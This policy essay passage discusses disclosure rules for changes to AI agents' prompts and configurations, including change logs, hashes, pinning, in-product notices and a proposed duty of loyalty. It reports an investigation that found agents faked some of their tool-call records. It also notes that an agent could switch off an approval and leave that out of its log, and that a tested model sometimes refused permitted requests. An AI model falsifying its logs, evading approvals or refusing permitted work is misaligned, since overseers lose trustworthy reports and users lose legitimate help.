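Prompt text is a poor guide to an agent's behavior, which limits the value of the most obvious remedy, publishing the full prompt. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers and found conflicting claims about what system prompts can achieve. They warn that rules aimed at the text may give regulators a "false sense of control". Publication is most useful to researchers, who can test how the prompt affects behavior.

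The survey suggests "prompt cards" as summaries, which vendors would update quickly and adapt to different readers. The cards would pair a short guide with full details in the settings. But the sample guide describes the prompt as prioritizing safety and accuracy, which almost any vendor could say about almost any product. A more useful summary would describe an action, such as "The agent no longer asks before it installs packages."

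Change logs are already common, at least for models. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their models and found that eight keep public release notes, but only two flag changes relevant to safety. Gertler and colleagues want a more detailed record of each release and each run of the agent. For every material change, it would give the old and new values, who requested and authorized it, how long it lasted and whether anyone reversed it. They recommend generating the record from the configuration itself where possible, because a separate document soon goes out of date.

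The public version of this record can keep a prompt private by listing a hash in place of its text. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes whenever the text does. An auditor with access to the prompt can later confirm that it matches the hash.

A hash could also be the label users see. If two colleagues have different codes, they know their agents differ and can stop looking for the cause of different results in how they worded their requests. Replicate, a company that hosts AI models, already identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old versions available, according to Abraham and Bucknall. An agent would need a separate code for each feature, such as plans or permissions, because with ten independent tests running, two users would almost never share one overall code.

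Pinning lets a customer stay on one version of a model. Five of the nine companies document a way to do this, but the vendor can still change the prompts around a pinned model. Without a pin, the model can change while its name stays the same, as when DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Vendors would need to be able to override a pin to fix a security flaw, but they would have to tell the user. Most people would probably be content with limited choices like these, since 79% of the survey's participants wanted some influence over system prompts but only 8% wanted to edit them freely.

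Auditors can check what users can't, but only if the records are reliable. Gertler and colleagues point out that an agent able to turn off an approval could also leave that change out of its log. They cite an investigation of OpenAI's internal security tests in July 2026, which found that agents had faked some records of their tool calls, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts examined. An auditor should therefore compare the log with independent observations of what the agent does, and check the configurations that real customers are using.

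Outside testers could do some of this work too, but their contracts may hinder them. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be used against it. They propose legal protection for people who test systems in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight.

### A notice for the forty-line plan

Anthropic's plan-length test meets the trigger because it changed what users saw before approving. Plan mode could have shown everyone this notice, in which the dates and the opt-out setting are invented:

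> From March 9 to March 20, we are testing different formats for plans. Your plans may be shorter and less detailed than usual. You can ask for a full plan at any time, or turn off plan tests in settings. We will post the results here when the test ends.

The notice leaves out the 40-line figure, the text of the prompts, the user's test arm and the hypothesis about rate limits. A competitor would learn only that Anthropic was trying shorter plans, which any subscriber in the test could have noticed.

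The notice would go to every arm of the experiment, so that it affected the comparison as little as possible. Anthropic would also have had to lift the cap when someone asked for a full plan.

The version of the DETOUR Act introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2021 would have made large services tell users the "general purpose" of behavioral experiments at least every 90 days. A developer who knew only that a test was about rate limits would have no reason to look for missing steps, and a two-week test could end long before the notice arrived. To supervise an agent, users need to know how a test affects it while the test is running. The service can explain the purpose afterward in a closing message, such as "Some plans were limited to 40 lines. We ended the test because this had little effect on rate limits."

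### Would anyone read it?

Most users stayed on medium effort despite Anthropic's notices about the new default. They may have ignored the notices, though some may have read them and been happy with medium.

A notice can work even if few people read it. If one user in a thousand reads the change log, a change that reaches 100,000 users has 100 informed readers, who can test it and warn the others. An experiment on 3,000 users has only three. A log is therefore a reasonable way to announce a general change, but a small experiment needs a notice or label inside the feature it affects.

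The number of changes is a more serious problem. In the Hacker News thread that ramoz started, one commenter said a big technology company runs about 10,000 experiments at once, many of them on matters such as font sizes. The commenter is anonymous and the figure may not apply to companies that make agents, but it is useful for a rough calculation. If each experiment reached 3% of users, the average user would be in 300 of them. If only 1% of the experiments met the trigger, that user would be notified of three.

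Three notices are still too many to show as pop-ups. I would interrupt users only when the agent is about to gain access to something new or the power to do something new without asking. A notice about shorter plans can appear on the plan screen, and one about shorter explanations can appear beside the explanations. Minor changes can go in the log.

Broad reporting rules can also help people evade safeguards. The American Action Forum, a think tank, objected that the DETOUR Act would have covered the small algorithm tests that platforms run every day to reduce spam, and that scammers would use the reports to get around the changes. The narrower trigger leaves out spam filters. It covers the classifier that approves commands in auto mode, but a vendor could announce that the classifier now allows more network commands without publishing the classifier's rules.

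### Who would bear the cost?

Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that their triggers would raise compliance costs, expose vendors to more audits and make unannounced changes harder. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing changes, though that comparison will do little to reassure very small startups.

Their scorecard suggests that disclosure doesn't depend mainly on company size. Cohere, which is much smaller than OpenAI, earned 62.9% of the available points against OpenAI's 62.2%, while Meta came last with 21.6%. These scores are for models, however, and keeping records on a changing agent may be more work.

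A small vendor's costs depend mostly on which duties it has. Suppose it makes 50 prompt changes a year, and five of them require a notice that takes two hours to write. The notices would take ten hours a year. If the vendor also had to test all 50 changes on 200 tasks, before and after, at $1 a task, the tests would cost $20,000 a year. These figures are invented, but writing a notice will usually cost far less than measuring the effect of every edit.

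I would exempt small vendors from routine testing and audits, but still require them to give notice of effects they intend or already know about, because a small company's agent can delete a customer's files just as a large company's can. A weakness of this exemption is that it would give small vendors a reason not to look for unintended effects. However, a vendor that deliberately removes a permission prompt knows what it has changed without testing, so it would still have to give notice.

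Customers may demand some of this before any law requires it. Gertler and colleagues think institutional buyers and the leaderboards that rank agents are most likely to bring about disclosure, because they can make it a condition of purchase or ranking. They point to the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, which the US government promoted to make software supply chains easier to audit. If a bank insists on a log of permission changes, the vendor can give the same log to freelancers at little extra cost, though it is not obliged to.

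### A duty of loyalty

Disclosure leaves users to protect themselves. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (*Designing Loyalty*, 2026) argue that it works only for people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate what is disclosed, and who have another product to switch to. They propose that Congress impose a duty of loyalty on companies that develop or deploy agents, requiring them to act in a user's best interests within the task the user has delegated. The duty would start in sectors such as health care and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties to patients and clients.

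The company would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and could not steer users toward its own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests. An AI travel agent that books a more expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones would breach the duty. The company would also need users' consent to use their data for anything beyond the task, and separate consent before the agent takes certain high-stakes actions.

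This would protect users better than disclosure when a vendor gives its agent a hidden goal. A notice that the agent favors a sponsor might satisfy a disclosure rule, but the agent would still work against the user.

A duty of loyalty helps less with honest mistakes, which are more common in the recorded cases. A loyal company could also have added the 25-word limit. Motives can also be mixed, as they may have been when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, and a court might need internal documents to decide which reason mattered. A disclosure rule avoids that inquiry because the vendor must announce the effect whatever its reason.

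Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that private lawsuits would not be enough to enforce the duty, because users usually can't see a breach and each loses little. They also want companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC. Disclosure records would also help by showing which instructions the agent had when it booked the hotel. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner proposed a draft AI AGENT Act that would have agent providers register with the FTC and would ban agents from benefiting the provider "to the detriment of the user". It was still a discussion draft in August.

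Vendors could also accept such duties by contract without waiting for Congress. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found that none included them. But companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's agent in a limited role, because the firms need this to keep client communications legally privileged. Vendors can evidently operate under these duties when customers have the power to insist on them.

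Greenwood also wrote 47 scenarios to test whether an agent keeps such promises. After receiving a contract that spelled out its duties, GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, offered the user a chance to confirm in all 47. An AI judge found its full response satisfactory in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios. The model sometimes refused requests it had permission to carry out. The scenarios are few and hand-picked, and only three of them properly tested whether a conflict of interest swayed the agent.

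A vendor could rerun a test like this after every prompt change and might catch a disloyal instruction before it reached any customer. The test would not have caught a problem with the 40-line plans unless a scenario checked whether the plan left out a step the user needed to see.
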